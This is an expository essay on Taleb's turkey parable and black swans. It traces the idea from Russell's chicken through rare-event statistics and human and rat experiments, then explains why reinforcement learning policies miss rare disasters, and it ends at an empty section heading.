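# Overconfidence in learned policies and the black swan problem

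## What is the turkey problem?

The turkey problem is a situation in which confidence drawn from a run of good experience peaks just before a disaster that the experience could not have revealed. The name comes from a parable by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, about a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. The turkey has its best evidence of the farmer's kindness on the evening before the slaughter. Taleb had bankers in mind, but the same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. This training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If no disaster occurred during training, the policy has not learned to avoid one and may act as if disasters could not happen. Such a policy is overconfident because it acts with more certainty than its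 evidence supports.

### From Russell's chicken to Taleb's turkey

The parable began as a story about a chicken, which the British philosopher Bertrand Russell told in *On Induction*, a chapter of his book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell was asking what entitles anyone to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. The natural answer is that it always has, and he pointed out that animals form expectations in much the same way. A horse that has often gone along one road resists going along another, and domestic animals expect food when they see the person who usually feeds them. But the man who has fed the chicken every day of its life eventually wrings its neck, and Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the bird.

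Russell distinguished between the fact that repetition causes people and chickens to form expectations and the question of whether it gives them a good reason for those expectations. He answered the question with a principle of induction. If A has always been found with B, each further case makes it more probable that they will occur together next time, and enough cases bring that probability as close to certainty as one likes. The probability never reaches certainty, because a regularity sometimes fails in the end, as it did for the chicken. "Thus probability is all we ought to seek," he wrote. He argued that experience can neither prove nor refute the principle, because every inference from examined cases to unexamined ones already assumes it.

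Russell added that a probability is always relative to some body of data. A man who has seen a great many white swans can soundly argue that all swans are probably white, and the existence of black swans does not show that he reasoned badly. If he also knows that colour varies a great deal within many animal species, he should trust the induction less. Likewise, the chicken may have reasoned correctly from its data, which made another feeding likely, but it did not know about farming. Russell's "more refined views" are rules with fewer exceptions. "Unsupported bodies fall" fails for balloons, while the law of gravitation explains both the falling stone and the rising balloon. Similarly, "the man brings food" fails on the day he kills the chicken, while "the man raises chickens to eat them" explains both the feedings and the killing.

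Taleb (2007) replaced the chicken with a turkey in *The Black Swan*, in a chapter called "One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker". His essay *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008) gives a shorter version, in which 1,000 days of feeding confirm to the turkey's "statistical department", "with increased statistical significance", that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the turkey is unexpectedly killed.

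Russell's chicken shows that induction can fail, and Taleb focuses on the consequences of that failure. He argues that some decisions depend only on being right or wrong, as in a bet with a friend on a soccer game. Others also depend on the size of the gain or loss, and there a good record can mean very little. The turkey's forecast, for example, was correct on 1,000 days out of 1,001. The need for evidence is therefore asymmetric. A person can decline to play Russian roulette without proof that the gun is loaded, but playing requires evidence that it is safe. Taleb thinks a clean history is weak evidence of safety, because most histories of things prone to such disasters contain no disaster.

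### What makes an event a black swan

Taleb calls this kind of surprise a black swan, after the birds that Europeans did not know existed until they reached Australia. He gives it three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people construct explanations that make it look predictable. For the turkey, the slaughter has the first two attributes, and it would have the third if surviving turkeys later explained it as predictable.

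Whether an event counts as a black swan depends on what the observer knew, a point close to Russell's remark about data. In his technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb observes that the turkey's black swan is a white swan for the butcher, who has known the date all along. In a note to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue of *The Black Swan*, he makes the same point about the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He calls the search for an "objective" black swan, one that would hold for every observer, the most severe mistake readers make in interpreting his idea.

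Readers often confuse the turkey problem with fat tails, which are a property of quantities, not of observers. Height is thin-tailed. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable split is about 2.05 metres each. Wealth is fat-tailed, so if two randomly chosen people own $36 million between them, the most probable split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. An extreme total usually comes from several moderately unusual contributions when tails are thin and from a single extreme one when they are fat.

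The height example uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, and measures spread in standard deviations. The chance that a value lies more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135, so the chance of two such values in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of a single value more than six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion, which makes the pair about 1,800 times more likely. For fat-tailed quantities, a single huge value is more likely than two values half its size, once the values are large enough. An average computed from a sample that happens to lack the huge value can be badly wrong. Taleb insists that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and are "not about fat tails", although fat tails make the consequences worse.

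Taleb himself applied the turkey problem to banks. In 2006 he wrote that Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite" while its scientists considered the dangerous events unlikely. A friend of his had bought a package of subprime loans on the argument that 30 years of history showed the trade to be safe. By Taleb's count, the banking system then lost over $1 trillion, more than it had ever earned. In *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?* (2010) he also blames yearly bonuses, which gave managers a motive that the turkey analogy leaves out, by paying them to make bets with frequent small gains and rare ruinous losses. According to O'Rourke's review *The Black Swan, Second Edition* (2010), Taleb does not regard the crisis as a black swan, because it had happened before on a smaller scale. He can hold this view and still compare the banks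 to the turkey if a black swan is defined relative to the observer, since the crisis surprised the banks but not him.

### A robot that has only known dry floors

Applying the parable to machines requires some vocabulary. A hospital robot, for example, might carry parcels from a store room to the wards. Every floor was dry during its training.

The program that makes the robot's decisions is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns that observation (often with some memory of earlier ones) into an action, here a speed and a direction. The environment then supplies the next observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. One complete run of the task, from store room to ward, is an episode. The return is what the agent collects over the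 episode, which Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes as

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For tasks of a fixed and known length one can set $\gamma = 1$, and the return is then simply the total reward.

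Suppose the robot earns 100 points for a delivery, loses 1 point for every second it takes, and loses 2,000 points if it falls. A fast policy that delivers in 20 seconds has a return of 80, and a cautious one that takes 40 seconds has a return of 60. Standard training optimizes for the highest expected return, which is the average return over episodes, weighted by how often each kind of episode occurs. If neither policy ever falls on a dry floor, the fast one scores 20 points higher every time. The designers included a penalty for falling in the reward function, but it never affects these returns because the robot never falls.

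Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. For the fast robot, this estimate settles near 80 at the start of each delivery, and every additional dry delivery supports it, just as each feeding supports the turkey's expectation that it will be fed again.

The training distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in training and how often it meets each. Designers usually try to make it broad. Murphy gives the example of a video game that generates a new level for every episode, so that the agent has to learn what works across levels instead of overfitting to one. The hospital robot might train in hundreds of different corridors and cope well with one it has never entered. But all of those corridors were dry, so the robot learned nothing about grip from their varied layouts. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations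 of training and those of use, including entirely new situations and changes in how often familiar ones occur.

When the robot reaches its first wet floor, the policy still produces an action, which may well be to take the corridor at full speed. A policy is a function from inputs to actions, and ordinary training does not give it a special output for inputs unlike anything in training, though designers can add one.

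The agent faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance in the world. After enough deliveries, the agent can estimate well how often a nurse steps out of a doorway, but it still cannot tell whether one will do so during the next delivery. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The agent does not know how its wheels grip a wet floor, but a few slow trials, which it has not made, would go a long way towards settling the question. Murphy describes a class of problems in which a hidden parameter, fixed for the episode, governs how the environment behaves. One name for such a problem is an epistemic POMDP (for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made without seeing the whole state of the world). The floor's grip is a parameter of this sort.

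The distinction matters because only chance shows up in the training record. If the fast robot's returns all fall between 78 and 82, the narrow spread shows that chance has little effect on deliveries on dry floors, but it contains no information about wet floors. Taleb likewise warns investors not to mistake an absence of volatility for an absence of risk.

### Three situations in one parable

A wet floor can catch the robot out in three quite different ways, and the story of the turkey runs them together.

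It may be a *known risk that is rare*. Suppose the hospital's records show a spill on about one delivery in 5,000, and training happened to include none. Taleb calls such events grey swans. They are consequential and very infrequent but consistent with known statistics, so people can reason about them in the ordinary way. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1% risk of losing 1,000, which one can insure against for 15. Going without insurance costs 10 on average, so the premium is a bad bet by that standard, though most people would probably pay it. The robot's case is similar. If every spill caused a fall, the falls would reduce the fast policy's return by about 0.4 points per delivery on average, while its speed adds 20. It would remain the better policy by expected return even if the agent knew all about spills. If the hospital wants no falls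 at all, the problem is therefore the objective rather than the evidence.

It may be a *change in the world*. The hospital starts mopping its corridors during the day, and training data that were accurate when the engineers collected them no longer are. Russell made a similar distinction when he discussed the sunrise. A large body might hit the earth and stop its rotation, which would end the sunrises without breaking any law of motion, or the laws of motion might themselves stop holding. He found the second doubt the interesting one, because the only reason to expect the laws to continue is that they have continued so far. The robot's data likewise can't show whether the hospital will keep its mopping schedule.

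Or it may be a *possibility nobody has considered*. The floors were sometimes wet, but no one involved ever thought about grip. The simulator has no wet floors, the robot has no sensor that could detect one, and the tests do not cover them. No one can assign a probability to an event they have not thought of, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Examples are hard to give because an event stops being a black swan once someone acknowledges that it is possible, as Business Insider's *The life of a Thanksgiving turkey* (2015) notes. The wet floor works as an example only if the reader imagines designers who never thought of it.

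Lee and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected this last situation. They hypothesize that black swans can arise even in an environment that never changes, if people treat a low-probability event as impossible and also overestimate its reward. The usual view attributes black swans to unpredictable changes in the environment. Lee and colleagues formalize their hypothesis by comparing the real decision problem with the one people perceive, so what counts as a black swan still depends on the observer, as it does for Taleb. Their main example is the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, where they claim that only investors' perception changed in the final 72 hours. That reading of a single bankruptcy is contestable, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on it, since an unchanging world can contain things that nobody has thought of.

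Whether the turkey's slaughter counts as a change in the world depends on what the observer knows. To the turkey, day 1,001 looks like a change. But the butcher's schedule never changed, so the slaughter was really a possibility the turkey had not considered. A turkey with access to the farm's records would have known about the risk and known that it was not rare. The classification also depends on the length of time considered. Lee and colleagues prove that any black swan counts as belonging to an unchanging environment if the interval around it is short enough, in the extreme a single time step. A longer interval can also turn an apparent change into a regularity. If cleaners mop a corridor every night, the mopping is a change in the world for a robot trained by day but routine for the cleaners.

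## How much safety does a run of good experience prove?

A turkey can learn something from 1,000 days of feeding, and statisticians have standard methods for working out how much. The simplest methods treat the record as 1,000 good days and no bad ones. The answers are reasonable under the methods' assumptions, but those assumptions leave out the farmer's plans.

### What the count supports

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the *rule of succession* in the 18th century, when he was working on the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. To apply it to the turkey, suppose that every day has the same chance $p$ of a feeding. The turkey does not know $p$ and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ feedings in $n$ days, the probability of another one tomorrow is

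$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

which for 1,000 days is 1001/1002, or about 99.9%.

To see why, we can picture $p$ as a point that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each day is another random point on the same line, and the farmer feeds the turkey if the day's point lands below $p$. After 1,000 feedings, $p$ is the highest of 1,001 points. Tomorrow's feeding fails only if the new point lands above $p$, which would make it the highest of 1,002. Each of the 1,002 points is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of failure is 1/1002.

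The same picture works for longer periods. The turkey will get another 1,000 feedings only if $p$ is the highest of all 2,001 points. The highest point is $p$ if it is among the 1,001 that have already landed, which has probability 1001/2001, or about one half. So the turkey can be 99.9% sure of being fed tomorrow and still have only about an even chance of being fed for another 1,000 days.

The long forecast also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all values of $p$ as equally likely is equivalent to adding one imaginary feeding and one imaginary killing to the record. Statisticians often use an alternative that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, which is equivalent to adding half of each. This alternative barely changes the forecast for tomorrow, which becomes 99.95%, but it raises the chance of another 1,000 days from 50% to about 71%.

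Laplace calculated that 5,000 years of sunrises put the odds in favor of another at about 1.8 million to one, but added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Such knowledge can also lower the odds, as knowing about farming would for the turkey.

The *rule of three* needs no starting assumption about $p$. If the daily risk of slaughter is $q$, the probability of 1,000 safe days in a row is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. After $n$ safe days, the limit is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the turkey's daily risk is below 0.3%. They mean that a higher risk would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time, not that this turkey has a 95% chance of facing a smaller risk.

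A turkey's first 1,000 safe days are enough to rule out frequent dangers. If the daily risk of death were 1%, only about 4 turkeys in 100,000 would last that long. But the daily risk could still be as high as 0.3%, which would give the turkey only about one chance in three of surviving the next year. To bring that limit down to one in a million per day, the turkey would need three million safe days, or about 8,200 years.

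Both rules require the risk to be the same every day and each day's outcome to be independent of the others. They also require that nobody picked the turkey for study because it had survived. On a farm, the risk is not the same every day, because farmers raise turkeys on a schedule.

### Two keepers who feed alike

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can handle a schedule. To compare two hypotheses, one multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to the evidence:

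$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{record})}{P(B \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid A)}{P(\text{record} \mid B)}$$

Suppose the turkey considers three types of keeper. A kind keeper will feed it every day of its life. A careless keeper sometimes leaves the gate open, so each day the turkey has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by a fox. A fattening keeper will feed it for 1,000 days and kill it on day 1,001.

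A run of 1,000 feedings is certain under both the kind keeper and the fattening keeper, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Under the careless keeper, the run has a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, so it is some evidence against carelessness. If the turkey began by assigning a probability of 98% to the kind keeper and 1% to each of the others, it now assigns 98.6% to the kind keeper, 0.4% to the careless one and still about 1% to the fattening one.

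A more realistic turkey might suspect that it is being fattened without knowing the slaughter date. Suppose it thinks a fattening keeper is equally likely to choose any of the first 2,000 days. After 1,000 feedings, half the possible dates have passed, which halves the odds that it is being fattened. But if it is being fattened, the chance that the date is tomorrow has doubled from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so the risk that a fattening keeper will slaughter it tomorrow is about the same as on the first morning. If farmers tend to slaughter birds at a certain weight, the risk rises as the turkey grows.

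The turkey would learn more from something the two kinds of keeper do differently. If nine in ten fattening keepers weigh their birds but only one in ten kind keepers does, a single weighing multiplies the odds of a fattening keeper by nine. In the examples above, 1,000 feedings changed those odds by a factor of two at most.

The mistake is therefore in the list of hypotheses, not in the counting. Laplace's calculation covers every possible constant value of $p$, but not the possibility that $p$ changes on a date the farmer has chosen. Leaving a hypothesis out gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can then raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended keeping a little probability for anything that is logically possible, even that the moon is made of green cheese. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's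 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

That advice works for possibilities someone can name. A turkey could reserve 1% for "something else", but without knowing how probable 1,000 feedings would be if "something else" were true, it could not use the record to raise or lower that 1%.

### Rare events and missing turkeys

Taleb makes a similar point about what he calls the inverse problem. People see events, not the probabilities behind them, and many different probability distributions can fit the same observed events but differ on the events not yet observed. He argues that the problem is worst for rare events. He estimates that it takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of something that seems to happen once every 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for something that happens once every 5,000 days.

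Taleb's figures agree with the rule of three, since an event with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of happening at least once in 3,000 days. An estimate based on 3,000 days is still crude, because the event would happen three times on average but could easily happen once or five times. A probability for something much rarer must come from a theory. Taleb's example is a financial economist who told *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2007 that markets had just seen events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb points out that the economist could not have learned this from his own experience.

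In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Taleb measured how much a few extreme days matter in financial data. He calculated the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, of decades of daily price changes for 43 currencies, commodities, stock indices and interest rates. Kurtosis relies on the fourth power of each change, so large changes dominate it. With a normal distribution and 10,000 days of data, the largest single day should contribute about 0.6% of the total. It contributed 79% for the S&P 500 over 56 years and 94% for silver over 46 years, but only 2% for wheat. An analyst of the S&P 500 or silver who had stopped collecting data just before the largest day would have reached a very different estimate.

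Taleb's other argument is about survivorship. A catastrophe often removes its victim from the data, so the remaining records overstate the average result and understate the risk. If 1,000 turkeys each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every day, about 368 of them are still alive after 1,000 days. A researcher who visits that day and pools the survivors' histories finds 368,000 turkey-days without a death. The researcher applies the rule of three and concludes that the daily risk is below 1 in 120,000, when the true risk is more than 100 times higher. Tracking all 1,000 birds from the first day would have revealed about 632 deaths.

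The first researcher would have found perfect records whatever the risk was, so those records contain no information about it. The same is true of a list of only the investment funds still in business.

### What the statisticians replied

*The American Statistician* published several responses to *The Black Swan* in 2007. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site, collects extracts from them in *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*. One reviewer, R. Lund, accepted the book's central premise that extremes often matter more than averages, but objected to Taleb's example that the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling. One of those losses followed the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter, which no model of the casino's risks was likely to include. Lund asked what exactly such a model is a model of, and what its data represent.

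Taleb's turkey has data from 1,000 mornings with one keeper, but it wants to know what happens to turkeys in general. For that it needs data on other turkeys, such as the farm's records from last year. On this view the turkey used the wrong sample, a mistake statisticians routinely warn against. I think this answers the parable as told, but not every case Taleb has in mind. Sometimes no such records exist, because the system is new or the disaster has never happened to anyone.

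Other contributors were harsher. A. Brown, a friend of Taleb's, judged him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and thought these errors led him to overstate his case badly. The journal's editors, P. H. Westfall and J. M. Hilbe, recommended the book but accused Taleb of the turkey's error. They wrote that he had met a few statisticians who ignored outliers and had generalized from this small, biased sample to all statisticians. Taleb wrote in the same issue that the book criticizes statistics only in a "very narrow (but consequential) set of circumstances", and that statistics has been astonishingly successful in areas such as gambling theory and measurement error.

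The statistician Andrew Gelman liked *The Black Swan* more than Lindley did. In *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan* (2009), he argues that people misunderstand Bayesian statistics when they think its purpose is to compute the probability that a model is true. The model is never true, he says, in any area he has worked in. A statistician can instead check the fitted model against the data, find important features it fails to capture, and replace it. Gelman calls this "model shift", a term he takes from Robert, who had connected it with black swans.

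Unlike Bayes' rule alone, model checking does not need a complete list of hypotheses, but it does need data in which the model's failure is visible. A graph of the turkey's 1,000 identical feedings would show no problem until day 1,001. Checking could have helped if the turkey had also recorded its weight, or the number of other birds in the yard each November.

The parable also has a selection problem. People tell the turkey's story because it ends in slaughter. A pet parrot may have the same first 1,000 days and then live for decades, but people don't use it as a warning about induction. The parable shows that a perfect record can come before a disaster, but not how often that happens, which depends on what share of keepers are fattening their birds.

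The parable also doesn't show what the turkey should do. If it stopped eating out of suspicion, it would starve. A commenter on Gelman's post complained that Taleb's book seemed like "a prescription for paralysis by fear of the unknown". Taleb's own advice is to limit the harm a surprise can do instead of trying to predict it better, so the turkey could keep eating while it looks for a gap in the fence.

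### What people and rats do

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people treat rare events that they learn about from experience. They gave each of 100 students at the Technion in Israel three of the six choices below, each between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

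| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after a description | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
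| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

All six differences are in the same direction, although the second row's was not statistically significant. Students who had sampled the gambles chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted. The third row is closest to the turkey's situation. There, 36% of the students who read the description risked the loss of 32, compared with 72% of those who had sampled.

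Most of them had little chance to learn how likely the rare outcome was. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button, and seven presses miss a 10% event almost half the time. Across all six choices, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the third row, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often. Recent outcomes also had more influence. The later half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while the earlier half predicted only 59%. This reduces the influence of rare events because they are seldom recent.

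It is debatable whether this shows a bias in how people think. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that almost the whole effect came from the samples. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. On this reading, the students, like the turkey, reasoned normally from unrepresentative data.

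Later evidence mostly supports that conclusion. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices made from description and choices made from experience, but some of the difference remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

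*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly people can underweight a rare loss even when they have had plenty of opportunity to see it. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of doors, and after each choice they saw what both doors paid. One group could lose 4 points for sure or take a 10% risk of losing 40. After hundreds of trials, in the last three of six blocks, they still took the risk 79% of the time. Another group chose between a sure gain of 36 and a 90% chance of 40, so the rare outcome was an unremarkable zero. They took the risk 91% of the time. Mason and colleagues infer that people underweight rare events less when the events are also extreme, although one group faced losses and the other gains. The risky and safe doors had the same average payoff, so ignoring the danger did not lower the participants' payoff on average.

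Rats seem to have done the opposite. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events* (Degoulet, Willem et al., 2024, revised June 2026), 20 rats chose among four holes over 41 daily sessions. Poking a nose into a hole produced either sugar pellets or a time-out during which no hole worked. At two of the holes, time-outs usually lasted 3 or 9 seconds, sometimes 36, and rarely 240. At the other two, they always lasted 6, 12 or 15 seconds. Excluding the 240-second events, time-outs were slightly shorter on average at the first two holes, at 8.7 seconds against 9.3. Extreme events, including jackpots of 80 pellets, made up less than 0.5% of outcomes.

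Thirteen of the 20 rats mostly used the two safe holes, and about half of these 13 did so more than 90% of the time. They accepted slightly longer ordinary time-outs in exchange. Five others switched between a safe hole and a dangerous one and did not particularly avoid the long time-outs.

The most important difference between these rats and the turkey is that the rats had already experienced the disaster. During training, every rat experienced both kinds of extreme event at least four times, including in sessions where only the dangerous holes were open. Many of Hertwig and colleagues' students never saw the rare outcome at all. Mason and colleagues' participants did see it, but their rare loss was only ten times the sure loss and occurred 10% of the time. The rats' extreme time-out was much rarer and at least 16 times as long as anything at the safe holes. Animals in general don't handle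 rare events better than people do. Hertwig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which foraging bumblebees also underweighted rare outcomes.

The rat result also has weaknesses. The journal judged the evidence for a specific sensitivity to rare extremes "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that the dangerous holes also had the 36-second time-outs and more variable losses, so the rats may have disliked risk in general. Degoulet and colleagues reply that the 36-second time-outs were not enough to make the safe holes the better choice, and that people show similar patterns in preliminary tests without the intermediate outcomes. The positions of the holes are a more serious problem, because the researchers gave the safe schedules to each rat's two favourite holes and the dangerous ones to its two least favourite. They argue that a preference for certain positions cannot be the main explanation,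 because the rats used more than one hole. But the 13 avoiders mostly used their two original favourites, which a preference for position would also produce.

Degoulet and colleagues also compared the rats with a standard reinforcement learning model, which keeps a running average of the outcomes at each hole. This model reproduced the behaviour of almost none of the rats. A model with a separate weight for holes that could produce an extreme event fit 17 of the 20 better. For the avoiders, this weight typically acted as a penalty on the dangerous holes. It takes effect only after the first extreme event at a hole, so until then the model does not treat the hole as dangerous.

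## Why does reinforcement learning miss rare disasters?

Unlike the turkey in the black swan problem, a reinforcement learning agent influences its own evidence, because its policy helps determine which situations it meets. It can still miss a rare disaster in three ways. Training may never produce the disaster, the agent's network may forget a disaster it once learned to avoid, or the agent may act as if the training situations were the only ones that exist. Enough extra data can usually fix the first problem. It does not fix the second, and it fixes the third only if it comes from new situations.

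### One disaster in 10,000 episodes

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice between two actions. The safe action earns 0. The risky action earns 1, but one time in 10,000 it also costs 50,000. Its true average is

$$1 - \frac{50{,}000}{10{,}000} = -4$$

so the agent should always choose the safe action.

An agent that tries the risky action 1,000 times has about a 90% chance ($0.9999^{1000}$) of never seeing the disaster, in which case it estimates the action's value at 1. One disaster makes the estimate −49, and two make it −99. The estimates average −4 across many such agents, but no single agent's estimate is close to that.

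The estimate also looks more precise with every episode. Suppose the ordinary reward varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If no disaster has occurred yet, an engineer who calculates the standard error (the typical error of an average) gets 0.05 after 100 episodes and 0.016 after 1,000. But the standard deviation with disasters included is about 500, so the correct standard error after 1,000 episodes is about 16. The engineer's figure is too small by a factor of 1,000 because the record contains no disasters.

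More data helps. After 30,000 risky episodes, the agent has a 95% chance of having seen at least one disaster. After 62,500, the true average is two standard errors below zero, which is roughly when a statistician would start to trust the sign of the estimated average. These episodes are much easier to run in a simulator than on a real machine. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for one policy on the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

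### What this does to a policy gradient

A policy gradient method changes the policy directly, making actions likelier when high rewards followed them. In the simplest version, the policy for this task has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and takes the risky action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After each episode with return $G$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \theta}$$

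where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The derivative is $1-p$ for the risky action and $-p$ for the safe one. A safe episode changes nothing, because its return is 0. An ordinary risky episode raises $\theta$ by $\alpha(1-p)$, and a disaster lowers it by 49,999 times as much.

The average update is $-4\alpha p(1-p)$, which correctly favours the safe action. For an agent that starts by choosing at random, this is $-\alpha$ per episode. But if no disaster occurs, its average update is $+0.25\alpha$, which favours the risky action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent takes the risky action about 99% of the time after 1,000 episodes without a disaster.

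The general problem is the variance of the gradient estimate. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) works through a gradient that is zero except in a rare event of probability $q$. For its average to equal $G$, its value in the rare event must be $G/q$, which makes its variance

$$G^2\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the gradient estimate from one episode has a standard deviation about 100 times its average. Averaging over 10,000 episodes reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and averaging over a million reduces it to a tenth of the signal. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a matching limit for rewards that occur only in a rare event. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample is at most the square root of the event's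 probability, or 1/100 here.

In principle, one disaster is enough to correct the policy. If it happens when $p$ is 99%, the update lowers $\theta$ by about 50, and the agent practically never takes the risky action again. Engineers usually prevent such huge updates because they make training unstable. A common method is advantage normalization, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

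$$\tilde{A} = \frac{\hat{A} - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better an outcome was than expected. The advantages in the current batch of episodes have mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

This rescaling can greatly shrink the effect of a disaster that appears in the training data. If half the episodes in a batch of 1,000 are risky and none ends in disaster, each risky episode has a normalized advantage of +1 and each safe one −1, and the batch raises $\theta$ by $0.5\alpha$. If one risky episode ends in disaster, its loss of 50,000 inflates the standard deviation that divides it, so its normalized advantage is only about −32, and the batch lowers $\theta$ by just $0.016\alpha$. About 95% of batches contain no disaster, so training favours the risky action on average, however many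 batches it uses. In this task, the average update turns against the risky action only when a single batch holds more than about 100,000 episodes.

Designers can leave the normalization out. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) did so because normalization makes updates too aggressive once a policy is nearly optimal, a reason unrelated to disasters. Without it, training reward was about the same, and results improved on a mathematics competition held out from training.

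### Tests with rare events

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks with rare events. In one task, a four-legged "ant" had a 5% chance of damage whenever it ran faster than a speed of 2, and damage ended the episode with a large penalty. An ordinary policy gradient method improved for about 750 updates, and then its expected return dropped sharply because the ant had learned to run too fast. In another task, a simulated cheetah had a target speed of 2 in 98% of episodes and 4 in the rest, with a large bonus for the higher target. The ordinary method failed to learn from the rare bonus.

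Paul and colleagues got better results by making the rare event more frequent in the simulator. For the ant, their method settled on a damage probability of around 50%, and fixed probabilities between 30% and 70% eventually worked as well. They also tried running every possible setting and weighting each by its true probability, so that the rare event was always in the sample. This beat the ordinary method but not theirs, which suggests that missing samples were only part of the problem. Their approach needs a simulator with a setting that controls the event, so someone must already know about the danger.

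Rare successes cause a similar problem. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a text game in which a key normally opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The models first learned from recorded games, and the researchers controlled how often a player in those games switched to the hammer after the key failed twice. Reinforcement learning then compared groups of attempts at the same puzzle. A model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. In the task with the 50,000 loss, a model would likewise learn nothing from a group of attempts that all took the risky action and avoided the loss.

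When the recorded games showed the switch in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training also reduced the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. But with four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A run had a 50% chance of learning when the expected number of groups containing a successful switch was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. The training budget was therefore the main obstacle. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied a useful action that the models rarely tried, not a disaster, but caution can also be a useful action that models rarely try.

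### Learning to avoid a disaster, then forgetting it

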